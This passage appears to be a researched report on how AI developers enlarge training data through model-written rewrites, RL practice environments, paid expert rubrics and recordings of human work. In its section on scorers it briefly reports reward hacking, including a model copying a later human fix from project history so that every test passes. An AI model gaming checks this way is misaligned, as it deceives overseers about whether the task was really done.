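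The model that rewrites the text doesn't need to be large. Kang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using models above about 8 billion parameters, and the 2026 study found little benefit above 1 billion for most prompts. The instructions given to the model mattered more than its size. Asking for tutorials and similar teaching formats worked better than asking for plain paraphrase. Tramel estimates that writing 1.9 trillion tokens with a 12-billion-parameter model takes about 15% as much computation as training an 8-billion-parameter model on 6.3 trillion tokens.

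A model can also outperform the model that wrote part of its training data. Roberts and colleagues trained a 22-billion-parameter model on a mixture containing 32% rewritten text, using about a tenth of the computation used to train the rewriter. The new model predicted text better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 sources. It also did better than an equally large model trained only on web text, although Qin and colleagues had projected that paraphrases would stop helping models larger than 7 billion parameters.

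### Getting more out of a small collection

A hospital's guidelines or a company's manuals may be too short for a model to learn from in one pass of training. In synthetic continued pretraining, a developer has a model write many new documents about such a collection, then trains an existing model on those new documents. For example, the developer can list the people, objects and ideas in a document and have the model write a short text on how each pair is related. A document with 20 such items has 190 pairs, so a few pages can produce enough text for a small book. The facts all come from the source, but the new texts state connections that a reader of the original would have to work out.

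Another version copies how students study. Tramel describes an experiment in which Lin and colleagues had models turn source texts into timelines, concept maps and memory aids. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on this material matched the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 at recalling rare facts. The gain is substantial, though recalling facts is a narrower skill than using them.

A third method is to write out the reasoning behind a text. A mathematics paper, for example, may skip the steps between two equations. A developer can ask a model to fill in those steps and then train on the paper and the added reasoning together. Vladimir Nesov suggested something close to this in the 2022 debate about Hobson's post. NVIDIA uses a variant in which one model reads a passage, for example on a chemical reaction, and writes a difficult question about it. A model then answers the question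 step by step without seeing the passage, so it has to reason rather than copy.

Akter and colleagues tested how much it helps to include reasoning data in pretraining. Tramel reports that they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, a fifth of which was worked reasoning in mathematics, science and code. It scored 49.9% on programming tests, against 40.9% for a model trained without that material. After both models went through RL, the gap was larger on a harder programming test, at 32.4% against 13.2%. The reasoning data seems to have given RL a better starting point. But it also covered more mathematics and code, so the written-out steps may not explain all of the improvement.

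### Repeating good text or rewriting it

Patel and Han did not settle whether a developer with a small, carefully filtered corpus should repeat it in training or use a model to enlarge it. Several other groups have compared the two approaches.

*BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained on 20 billion tokens each. One was trained on 20 billion tokens of web text without repetition, and the researchers treated its score as the ceiling. A second was trained twice on the same 10 billion tokens. A third was trained on 10 billion tokens of web text and 10 billion that a model had written by continuing web documents. Tramel's summary of the results suggests that simple continuations did not beat the ceiling, while training on the researchers' more varied rewrites gave a score of 50.4%, which was 4.2 percentage points above it. Moonshot's staff reported a similar benefit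 from variety when they trained Kimi K2. Training once on each of ten different rephrasings worked at least as well as training ten times on one rephrasing.

These comparisons share a weakness. If the rewriter has trained on far more text than the student, its rewrites can include knowledge that the small corpus lacks. The student then learns indirectly from the rewriter's training data as well, so the comparisons offer little guidance on what to do when no larger source is available.

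Roberts and colleagues largely avoided this problem. They trained a rewriter the same size as the student on 5 billion tokens of educational web text. They then used a stronger model's rewrites of 1,000 documents, about 7 million tokens in all, to teach the rewriter to follow instructions. The rewriter turned the web text into tutorials, tables, lists of common questions and mathematical explanations.

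They also counted the computation used for rewriting. Reading a page and writing a new version of the same length adds about 4 operations per parameter for each token to the 6 that training takes, so a rewritten token takes two thirds more computation than a repeated one. The computation needed to train on 24 passes over the original corpus, or 120 billion tokens, is enough to produce and train on only 72 billion tokens of rewrites.

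Even so, on general web text, the best mixture of original text and rewrites had a lower loss than the best result from repetition at every model size up to 3 billion parameters. With repetition alone, the models began to overfit when the budget exceeded three passes. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% with a budget of three passes to 71% with a budget of 24. Mixtures with rewrites were also better in mathematics and code at every budget, but in question answering, repetition was slightly better up to a budget of six passes.

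A developer with a small, good corpus should therefore repeat it a few times and use a growing share of any further computation on rewrites. The gains were smaller when Roberts and colleagues started from a different web corpus, and nobody has run the same comparison with trillions of tokens. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model with 400 million parameters and 0.8 billion distinct tokens, and describes human text as underused rather than exhausted. Developers can also combine rewriting with the method of Sedova and colleagues, who found that scarce text can usefully be repeated many more times if it is mixed with plentiful text.

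### Which shortages model-written text relieves

Synthetic text helps most by improving the quality of training data. The web already contains explanations of almost every school subject, but they are often careless or incomplete, and a model can make them clearer and add the missing steps. It can also translate a program into another programming language and run both versions to check that they give the same results. Rewritten code can be better training material than the best existing code. In one study that Tramel cites, a model trained on rewritten code scored 17 percentage points higher on a programming test than one trained on code that researchers had only filtered for quality.

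Text written by models can ease a data shortage, but only to a limited extent. Kang and colleagues' best mixtures still needed two thirds human text. If a tenfold reduction in the data needed held for the largest models, it would delay a shortage by a little over two and a half years at the growth rate Epoch assumed for training sets, or by nearly six years at the slower growth rate of disclosed training sets.

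Model-written data can supply missing knowledge if a model can work it out from text the developer already has, or if another model already has it. When Roberts and colleagues added rewrites to the training of their 22-billion-parameter model, its loss on Wikipedia text fell only from 0.726 to 0.716 bits per byte, but its loss on computer code fell from 1.106 to 0.694. The rewriter had trained on large collections of code that were absent from their model's web text, so its rewrites probably passed on some of that knowledge. This works well for a developer who is catching up with existing models, but it doesn't help with a skill that no model has yet.

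The remaining gaps are facts and skills that nobody has recorded. A model can write a plausible account of how an expert builds a financial model in Excel, and may get most of the steps right. But the developer can't find the wrong steps by having a model rewrite the account. They need an expert to check the work or a way to test the result.

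## Practice tasks and paid experts as a source of data

If developers can score the results of a task, they can have a model practise it through reinforcement learning (RL) without anyone writing out how to do it. For example, one broken program and a set of tests can give a developer thousands of scored repair attempts to use as training data, and each extra attempt requires only more computing power.

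Practice can also supply information that rewriting can't. A model that rewrites existing text adds no facts about the world, by the data processing inequality. Running a program shows whether it works, which nobody may have written down before. But a practice task contains only what its builders put into it. A model can learn from a copy of Excel how Excel behaves, but not how an accountant decides what belongs in the spreadsheet.

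### What one pass or fail can teach

A result that everybody expected carries little information. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information in one pass-or-fail result, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When a model succeeds at a task 50% of the time, the result of each attempt provides 1 bit of information. When it succeeds 1% of the time, a success is rare and so provides 6.6 bits, while a failure provides only 0.0145 bits. The average is 0.01 × 6.6 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits per attempt, so about 12 attempts at the harder task provide as much information as one attempt at the easier one.

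| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Chance that 64 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | practically zero |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 53% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 94% |

Some training methods, such as DeepSeek's, compare a model's attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing when every attempt fails. If it succeeds 0.1% of the time, a developer needs 693 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success.

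In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on simulated tasks. At first it scored close to zero on two of them, a shopping website and a science laboratory. On the shopping website, 20 steps of reinforcement learning raised its score to 34.4%. In the science laboratory, its score stayed near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning, and the researchers had to train it on expert demonstrations before practice could work.

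A few demonstrations may be enough. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for mathematics problems that a model solved only after dozens of attempts, or not at all in 256. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 such problems and then returned to RL. Averaged over five models, the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by half a point.

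Another remedy is to start with easier tasks. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on the easy tasks in a simulated shop, and its success rate on the hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%.

Developers can also grade each step of a task instead of only the final result. Suppose a job has 50 steps and the model gets each right 90% of the time. It completes the whole job in about one attempt in 200, so a single pass-or-fail grade at the end provides 0.05 bits of information. Grading every step provides 0.47 bits per step, or 23 bits for the whole job, about 500 times as much. However, the grader must know what a good step looks like, which for long professional tasks usually requires an expert.

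### Building the tasks

Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at AI labs and companies that make practice tasks for Epoch AI, which published the answers in January 2026. The industry distinguishes between an environment, the setting a model acts in, and the tasks it attempts there. Each task has a prompt and a grader. One environment might be a copy of Airbnb with realistic listings, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city for certain dates. Another might be a copy of Excel, where the model has to make a pivot table and the grader compares it with a reference solution.

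A copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks. A software project more often supplies only one, but developers can collect these tasks automatically. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026) describes a public pipeline that starts with 450,000 code changes from GitHub. It keeps a change only if at least one test fails without it and every test that should pass does pass with it. This leaves 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the original changes. Developers can also have a model add bugs to working code, which produces more tasks but less realistic bugs.

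Tasks need to be set at the right difficulty because a model learns little from those it always passes or always fails. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want the model to succeed on a task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested including some tasks that the model can't yet do, since they become learnable as it improves, and dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. The developer therefore has to keep buying harder tasks as the model improves.

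### What a task costs

Most tasks sell for $200 to $2,000, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees, but rare and complicated software tasks sell for $20,000. The environment costs extra: a simple copy of a website is about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product such as Slack can cost $300,000. A lab that wants to be the only customer pays four to five times as much.

The computation for practising a task can cost more than the task itself. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, expected that an average attempt would soon run to half a million tokens. They valued the tokens at $15 per million, which was then the price of output from xAI's model Grok 4, and assumed 64 attempts per task:

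500,000 × $15/1,000,000 × 64 = $480

A developer who uses the task in five training runs spends $2,400. Erdil and colleagues conclude that buying $100 tasks to save money makes no sense, because bad tasks waste the computation. They founded Mechanize, which sells carefully made tasks, so they have a financial interest in this conclusion.

Their figure is probably too high for the average task. They say attempts at the time averaged 100,000 tokens, and the $15 price includes any profit the seller makes. At 100,000 tokens per attempt and a third of the price, the cost falls to $32 per run, or $160 over five runs. An estimate discussed on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to a dollar each. One commenter there thought this was 10 to 100 times too low, because a training run might include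 10,000 attempts. But a run normally spreads its attempts over many tasks.

Spending on environments is large for a young industry but small compared with what the labs spend on computing. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. By comparison, OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

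### The work of hired experts

Programmers can build a copy of an accounting system, but they don't know which accounting tasks are worth practising or what a good answer looks like. Labs hire accountants, doctors and lawyers to supply this kind of knowledge, usually through specialist firms such as Surge, Mercor and Handshake. Kourabi and Patel put Surge's revenue at close to $1 billion a year in January 2026. They also believe OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic and many other labs.

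The experts design tasks, write model solutions and decide how to score answers. For work without a single right answer, they write a rubric, a list of things a good answer must do. An accountant might supply a folder of receipts that includes two duplicates and ask for an expense report. The rubric could give points for leaving out the duplicates, using the right exchange rate and flagging a meal over the firm's limit. Another model can then apply the rubric to thousands of attempts. Ten yes-or-no criteria provide up to 10 bits of information per attempt, but no more than 3.5 if the grader reports only the total score.

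*Corecraft* reports the results of training the open model GLM 4.6 in a simulated customer support department, with tasks and rubrics written by experts. After one pass through the tasks, the model's success rate on new tasks from the same department rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. It also improved by 7.4% on a separate test of retail customer service.

Good tasks are hard to produce in bulk. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that managing experts and checking their work is harder than finding them. One worry is that contractors paid by labs for human judgement will secretly have a chatbot write the answers.

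### Whether practice adds abilities

How far this can replace human-made data depends on what a model gains from practice. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning (RL) using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

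Suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. After RL, it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 1% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model has a 92% chance of solving each one, while the trained model can solve only one of the two.

Yue and colleagues read the original models' reasoning on some of the hardest problems to check whether the right answers were lucky guesses, and most were not. They concluded that RL makes a model more reliable at what it can already do but adds no new kinds of reasoning. Training on solutions from a stronger model did add new kinds. If this is generally true, RL gets more out of the pretraining data but can't replace it.

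Even so, reliability is a large part of what customers pay for, because a model that is right once in a hundred attempts is useless to anyone who can't tell which attempt was right.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute what the comparison shows. They tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed 256 times and found that RL made some of them solvable. But the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems, which hid the gain. They blame too much practice on problems that the model had already learned. If the model gets one of eight attempts at a problem right, its success rate is probably high enough that 256 attempts will almost certainly include a success. Further practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it makes the model's solutions more alike.

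The numbers fit this explanation. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass over the training problems, the success rate on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% within 256 attempts. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, the success rate within 256 attempts on the harder tests rose above the original model's. Their method penalised every failure instead of comparing attempts within a group, so a problem still changed the model when all eight attempts failed.

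The gain in ability is less impressive than the explanation. With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained with the paper's final recommended method scored within half a point of the original model on three tests. It scored ten points higher on AIME 2025, but that is a difference of only three of the competition's 30 problems.

Experiments give clearer answers when researchers know everything a model was trained on, though these experiments use artificial tasks. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, taught a small model rules for replacing a group of letters with a single letter. One rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". They then set it puzzles that took too many steps to fit within the length limit. On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of 32 puzzles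 in 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model could solve such puzzles within 16 attempts, because it had learned to merge steps and go straight from "bae" to "a" without ever being shown a merged step.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found no such invention of new methods. They taught small models an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic, in which some problems are easier to work forwards from the start and others backwards from the result. A model that had seen both methods learned through RL which one suited each problem, and got at least 95% right. Models that had seen only one levelled off at about 60% or 50%, depending on the method, and none discovered the other.

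Merging known steps is a smaller discovery than finding a new method, so both results can be right. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers another way to reconcile the two camps. It reports that RL adds real ability if pretraining covered the task only thinly and the practice problems are just beyond what the model can do. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily.

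Longer training is another proposed answer. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 experiment in which prolonged RL enabled a model to solve some problems that the original model had failed despite extensive sampling. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) explains this in two stages: early training narrows a model's range of solutions, and later training widens it. But Chen and colleagues found that the range kept narrowing through 20 passes over the same 7,500 problems. Longer training probably helps only with a continuing supply of suitably hard problems, so the question of where to get the tasks remains.

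All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the leading labs train far larger models on far more tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI used the same pretrained model for 18 months, from o1 to the GPT-5 series, and got its improvements from RL and other later training.

### Practising skills separately or together

A job usually combines many skills, and practising them one at a time may not be enough. *OMEGA* (2025) describes models that learned pairs of mathematical skills through RL. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed on problems that needed both.

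He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models to change a list or another data structure, for example by inserting the number 4 at position 2. Models that practised single changes got better at those but hardly improved at carrying out a series of them. Models that practised whole series got better at both. In a series, an early mistake spoils everything after it, and the model has to work from states that never come up when it makes one change at a time.

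A more hopeful experiment, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), seems at first to contradict this. The model already knew how to apply each of several text-changing functions, and it learned through RL to apply one to the output of another. It could then handle longer chains than it had practised, and it could combine skills in a different kind of task without having practised any of the combinations there. Training it to imitate the same data did not have these effects.

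But Yuan and colleagues gave their model practice in combining, while the training in *OMEGA* and the single-change training in He and colleagues' study did not. Together, the results suggest that a model has to practise combining, and that the skill then carries over to new combinations. If so, a developer would need some tasks that cover a whole piece of office work, but not one for every possible sequence of steps.

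### From one environment to the next

The cost of covering the economy with practice tasks depends most on whether practice in one setting helps in another. Xi and colleagues trained each model in one of five simulated settings and tested it in all five. A 3-billion-parameter model's success at household chores rose from 13% to 92% after it practised them. Averaged over the five settings, the 3-billion-parameter models gained 51 points where they had practised and 3 points elsewhere. The 7-billion-parameter models gained 41 and 3. Practice sometimes made models worse in other settings. After training in a simple grid world, the larger model's success at online shopping fell from 29% to 10%.

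In this experiment, adding settings broadened the model's abilities more than adding practice within a setting. A model that trained in one setting after another kept most of what it had learned earlier.

Some settings also help more than others, and realism doesn't explain the difference. Liu and colleagues found that practising Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box across a grid, prepared a model for laboratory tasks better than household chores did, although the chores look much more like laboratory work. The useful settings gave the model a lot of information to sort through and required long plans. Adding irrelevant details to the descriptions a model read during practice made it do better in unfamiliar settings.

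*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports stronger transfer for a different skill. The researchers used RL to teach a model to predict how a computer would respond to typed commands. The model's score on this task rose from 32.8 to 47.0, and its scores for predictions about software projects, web searches and calls to other tools rose by 11.5, 11.8 and 5.0 points. They take this as a sign that the model learned general facts about how environments behave. But part of the improvement may have come from quickly learning what sort of answer the test required, since it appeared within ten steps of training and the model had never practised this kind of prediction before.

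Mechanize's founders hope that transfer will become much stronger with enough variety in training. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares RL today with language models before GPT-3, when developers had to fine-tune a model for each task. GPT-3 could do many tasks from a few examples in the prompt because it was trained on such a wide range of text. Barnett and colleagues think practice in thousands of varied environments will likewise produce RL models that adapt quickly to new work.

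Barnett and colleagues estimate that this would take about 10,000 years' worth of tasks, measured by how long people would need to do them. DeepSeek's R1 model practised on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. Using a thousand times as much computation in the same way would take 6,000 years of tasks, which they round up to 10,000. They would get many of these tasks by having models rebuild existing software from a detailed description and checking each copy against the original program.

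Other work supports varied practice. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that new environments with different rules teach a model more general skills than extra tasks under the same rules. In an experiment in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model that practised on 20,000 artificial programming problems of four kinds did better on mathematics than one that practised on 25,000 real contest problems of one kind. On a larger scale, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro practised in hundreds of fields and became much better at exploiting security flaws, although Moonshot had removed the security tasks.

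On the opposite view, which is close to Dwarkesh Patel's, developers are buying one ability at a time, and a new model is better at spreadsheets because somebody sold the lab spreadsheet tasks. Kourabi and Patel similarly attribute improvements in PowerPoint and Excel directly to additional RL. For *Echoverse*, Microsoft focused on depth, building only twelve environments and repeatedly improving them wherever the model failed. Microsoft reports that training in all twelve raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 36.5% to 67.1%.

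Buying each ability separately might still be affordable. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks for its V3.2 model, according to Kourabi and Patel. The same number for each of 1,000 occupations, at $2,000 a task, would cost $49 billion. If 1,000 tasks per occupation were enough, the cost would be $2 billion. In the experiments with small models, practice helped a little with unfamiliar work and helped more as the training became more varied, which supports a position between the two views. Nobody has published a comparable test of a leading model, with whole types of work left out of its practice.

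### The case for experience over human data

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, expect practice to overtake human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that models trained on human text have become very general, but that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from the results of their own actions. Human data is a fixed collection of what people already know, while experience improves with the agent, because a stronger agent reaches situations that a weaker one never would. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) quotes their forecast that experience will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems".

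Physics World reports that Silver made the same argument at a conference in Heidelberg, where he compared the agents he envisions to a baby exploring its world. If he and Sutton are right, the size of the web will hardly matter in the long run.

AlphaZero shows that this can work when the rules are known and a game takes seconds. Language models depend on human data more than AlphaZero did, because they need some initial successes to learn from, and so far those have come from pretraining and demonstrations. Real experience also fits current methods poorly, because they have a model attempt the same task many times from the same starting point. A support agent, for example, can't repeat the same conversation with the same customer, and Liu and colleagues point out that records from products in use mostly contain one attempt per task.

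### Which tasks have reliable scorers

Edward Sun, a researcher at OpenAI, told The Decoder that a developer who can judge whether a result is good can reliably train a model to get better at the task. OpenAI trained its computer-using agent this way on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once. The range of tasks that reinforcement learning can cover therefore depends on how many kinds of results someone can grade cheaply and correctly.

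| Task | How developers can score it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a known answer | Compare the final answer | Wrong reasoning can reach the right answer |
| Repairing a program | Run its tests | Badly designed code can pass |
| Rebuilding existing software | Compare its behaviour with the original's | The comparison may miss rare cases |
| Finding a figure or filling in a spreadsheet | Compare with a reference solution | A different but valid solution may fail |
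| Slides, reports and customer support | Have a model apply an expert's rubric | The rubric may leave out what matters |
| Managing people or setting a strategy | No dependable method | Results come late and have many causes |

Even good scorers need constant attention, because a model in training tends to find ways of scoring well that are easier than doing the task, which developers call reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees said resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality in an environment. In one known trick, a model that has to fix a program looks through the project's later history and copies the fix a person made, which passes every test but teaches the model to look up answers.

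Rubrics make it possible to train AI systems on more kinds of work, but they shift the difficulty to the people who write them. An expert can list what a good market report contains. When two reports meet every item on that list, the expert will find it harder to explain why a client would act on one and not the other.

Barnett and colleagues are optimistic about software, but they doubt that practice on software tasks will make models good managers. A company that raises its prices finds out months later what happened to its sales, and by then a competitor may have closed or the economy may have slowed. The company gets only one result, because it can't go back and try other prices.

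## Work that leaves no written record

A model can practise repairing software because the broken program, the repair and the tests all exist as text. Most paid work has no comparable record, according to Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity*, published in May 2026. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable when people start aiming at it. Reed expects an AI system that improves itself inside a data centre to get much better at its tests without getting equally good at the jobs those tests are meant to measure.

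His argument has four premises:

1. Neither people nor machines get good at most tasks without practice.
2. AI companies lack the data for this practice, because most text about work describes it without recording it.
3. Learning from less data doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist.
4. Simulation can't supply the missing data.

He concludes that AI companies will get the data only by deploying their systems throughout the economy or by running parts of it themselves, such as factories where workers wear cameras.

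### Text about a task and a record of doing it

Reed supports the first premise by noting that a model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still be far from able to practise law. He also cites Mechanize's account of its own business, in which one engineer spends a week building an environment to fix one failure in a leading model. He infers that developers still add abilities one at a time. This inference was more convincing in May than it is now, because models have since won unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games with only the practice they got while playing. However, few jobs give feedback as clear as those games do.

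The second premise is the most original. Reed compares training language models on most subjects to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. A model that learns to predict sentences such as "a knight is strong in the centre of the board" becomes good at writing them, but its training doesn't penalise it for advice that would lose the game. A model that plays chess loses if it moves badly, and training then makes those moves less likely.

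His real example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. Anthropic's Claude can write convincingly about the game but, he says, isn't great at playing it. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. The internet has a huge number of programs, but no similar collection of business negotiations.

Commentary still helps. It usually includes the moves, and a beginner who has read a chess book needs fewer games to become decent. Written advice can therefore replace some practice. Pokémon walkthroughs probably did this for Claude, although a walkthrough is far more exact than most advice on how to negotiate.

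To support the third premise, Reed asks how good models would be at programming if the internet had never existed. He guesses that developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to bring models to their current ability, and he thinks most other kinds of work lack such a record today. The blogger willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, agrees that even a perfectly efficient learner can't use data that don't exist. He is more hopeful about what the data could do, and thinks leading models would be as good at accounting as at software if their training had covered it equally well.

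The third premise is true as long as nobody records the work. If a company starts recording it, the number of hours needed could be a hundred or a hundred million, depending on how efficiently the AI system learns.

### What a simulation leaves out

One of Reed's two reasons for doubting simulation is that a system can't tell whether it is improving at a task without access to the real thing. On SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real software, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A developer can ask those maintainers to check the solutions, but a model that practised running imaginary restaurants would have no real customers to tell it that the test was wrong.

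His other reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring together knowledge scattered among millions of people. Nobody can look up how many customers will switch to a new product, because many of them won't decide until they see it in a shop. Rivals will then change their prices. So even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator would lack the facts it needed. Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but the other players make his plans useless by about the fifth minute.

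But people don't have this information either. Someone who opens a restaurant has to guess what the neighbourhood wants and change the menu when the guess is wrong. An AI system that guessed and adjusted equally well would be as good a restaurateur, even if it had never practised on real customers. Unknown preferences are a better argument against the idea that a system could plan far better than any person without leaving the data centre, which is the idea Reed mainly attacks.

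Many jobs also depend little on what a market will do next. An insurance claims handler, for example, mostly applies existing rules to documents. Companies have records of what their customers bought, and a simulation based on them might predict the effect of a small price change fairly well, though not how customers would receive an entirely new product.

Tom Davidson of Forethought expects AI systems to build virtual tasks that closely resemble real ones, using information from paid experts and from companies that already use AI. Developers would then check the results on a few real tasks. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about untested simulations, but it still requires some information from outside sources.

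### Recording people at work

Davidson thinks the world could collect the missing data quickly if it wanted to. For each job, 1,000 people would record their screens and wear video cameras on their heads for four months. He puts the result at 300 years of experience, which is slightly low:

1,000 × 4/12 ≈ 333 years

Covering 900 occupations would take 900,000 recorders and produce 300,000 years of experience. At $10,000 per recorder, the project would cost $9 billion. That is not much more than the roughly $7 billion a year that willdepue estimates outside suppliers of AI data already receive.

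Whether 333 years is enough depends on how efficiently the AI learns. At 2,000 working hours a year, 333 years is about 670,000 hours. Waymo's cars have driven for nearly 7 million hours, ten times as long, to learn one skill. Davidson's plan therefore wouldn't work with an AI that learns as inefficiently as today's systems. He assumes that AI systems will be doing AI research by then and will have developed a method that needs no more data than a person does, which would make 333 years far more than enough.

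Recording more hours of work can't make up for what the recordings leave out. Suppose a claims handler opens a file, hesitates for ten seconds and sends it to the fraud team. The recording shows the hesitation and the decision, but not what made her suspicious. An employer could ask her to explain her reasoning aloud, but that would slow her down, and experienced people often can't say how they know something.

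Results that take a long time to appear are another problem. The 333 years consist of 1,000 separate four-month periods, each too short to show whether a new manager turned out well or a bridge needed early repairs. Following the same people for five years would capture more of these results, but the full data wouldn't be available until the end of that period.

Ten years of emails in an old company archive may include both a decision and its consequences, but they omit most of what people did between messages. A developer who wants to teach an AI system long-term judgement would need both the emails and a detailed record of the same work.

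Davidson expects an AI system to learn skills specific to one role by shadowing the one person who does the job, as an apprentice would. Each role could still be quick to learn, but there are many more roles than occupations, and each needs a willing teacher.

### Why firms keep their data

A manufacturer may have spent decades learning how to make a difficult part cheaply. If it lets an AI company train on its records, the AI company can sell the resulting model to the manufacturer's competitors. Davidson therefore considers refusal normal, and says the pitch that wins business customers today is "we will never train on your data". A reader commenting on *A Stargate for Data* also predicted that large firms would refuse, and added that many publishers who sold OpenAI access to their text in 2023 and 2024 now regret it.

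One solution is for the AI company to pay more. Suppose the manufacturer expects its know-how to bring in $100 million, while a model trained on it could earn $500 million across the industry. Both sides gain at any price between those figures. Davidson suggests the AI company could pay in its own shares, which would give the manufacturer part of the later profits.

He has more confidence in exclusive contracts, under which the AI company trains a separate model on the firm's data and only that firm may use it. The model then contains know-how that used to be in employees' heads, but competitors still can't get it. Learning is slower because nobody can pool the records of several firms. An exclusive contract can automate work at one company without easing the data shortage elsewhere.

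These deals can also fail. A chief executive may prefer running the company to selling what makes it special, or hold out for a better price. The firm may not trust the AI company to keep its promises, and employees have a reason not to help train their replacements. Davidson thinks competition will overcome most of this resistance, because firms that refuse AI will struggle once a rival has adopted it. A government department or the only hospital in a town faces much less of that pressure.

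### What AI companies record and buy

AI companies can most easily record their own workers. In April 2026, Meta told staff that it was installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) cites internal memos that Reuters had seen. In *Meta is watching workers' clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026), a Meta spokesperson told LeadDev that models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers, such as choosing from drop-down menus.

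Employees at first had no way to opt out of Meta's programme, and more than 1,800 signed a petition to end it, partly because the software might capture passwords and immigration documents. In June, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes. Then an engineer found that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations, and Meta suspended the programme. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that it was still suspended in mid-September and that Meta hadn't said whether it had trained any model on the recordings.

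Other companies use less intrusive records or pay for demonstrations. Holmes and Mann report in *How Microsoft, Meta, xAI Get AI Training Data From Their Employees* that Microsoft's leaders see the code written by the company's roughly 100,000 software engineers as an advantage in training coding models. In a project called Mercury, OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. These demonstrations could fill the gap described in Forethought's Excel example.

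AI companies also buy the archives of firms that have closed. The American low-cost airline Spirit shut down in May 2026, and Google won the bankruptcy auction for the airline's internal data with a bid of $10 million, against $7.5 million from Mercor, a supplier of expert data (Fortune, 2026). The archive contains about 100 million emails and 500 million messages from Microsoft Teams, an office chat program, so Google is paying less than two cents per email or chat message. The archive doesn't include passenger profiles or frequent-flyer information, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026).

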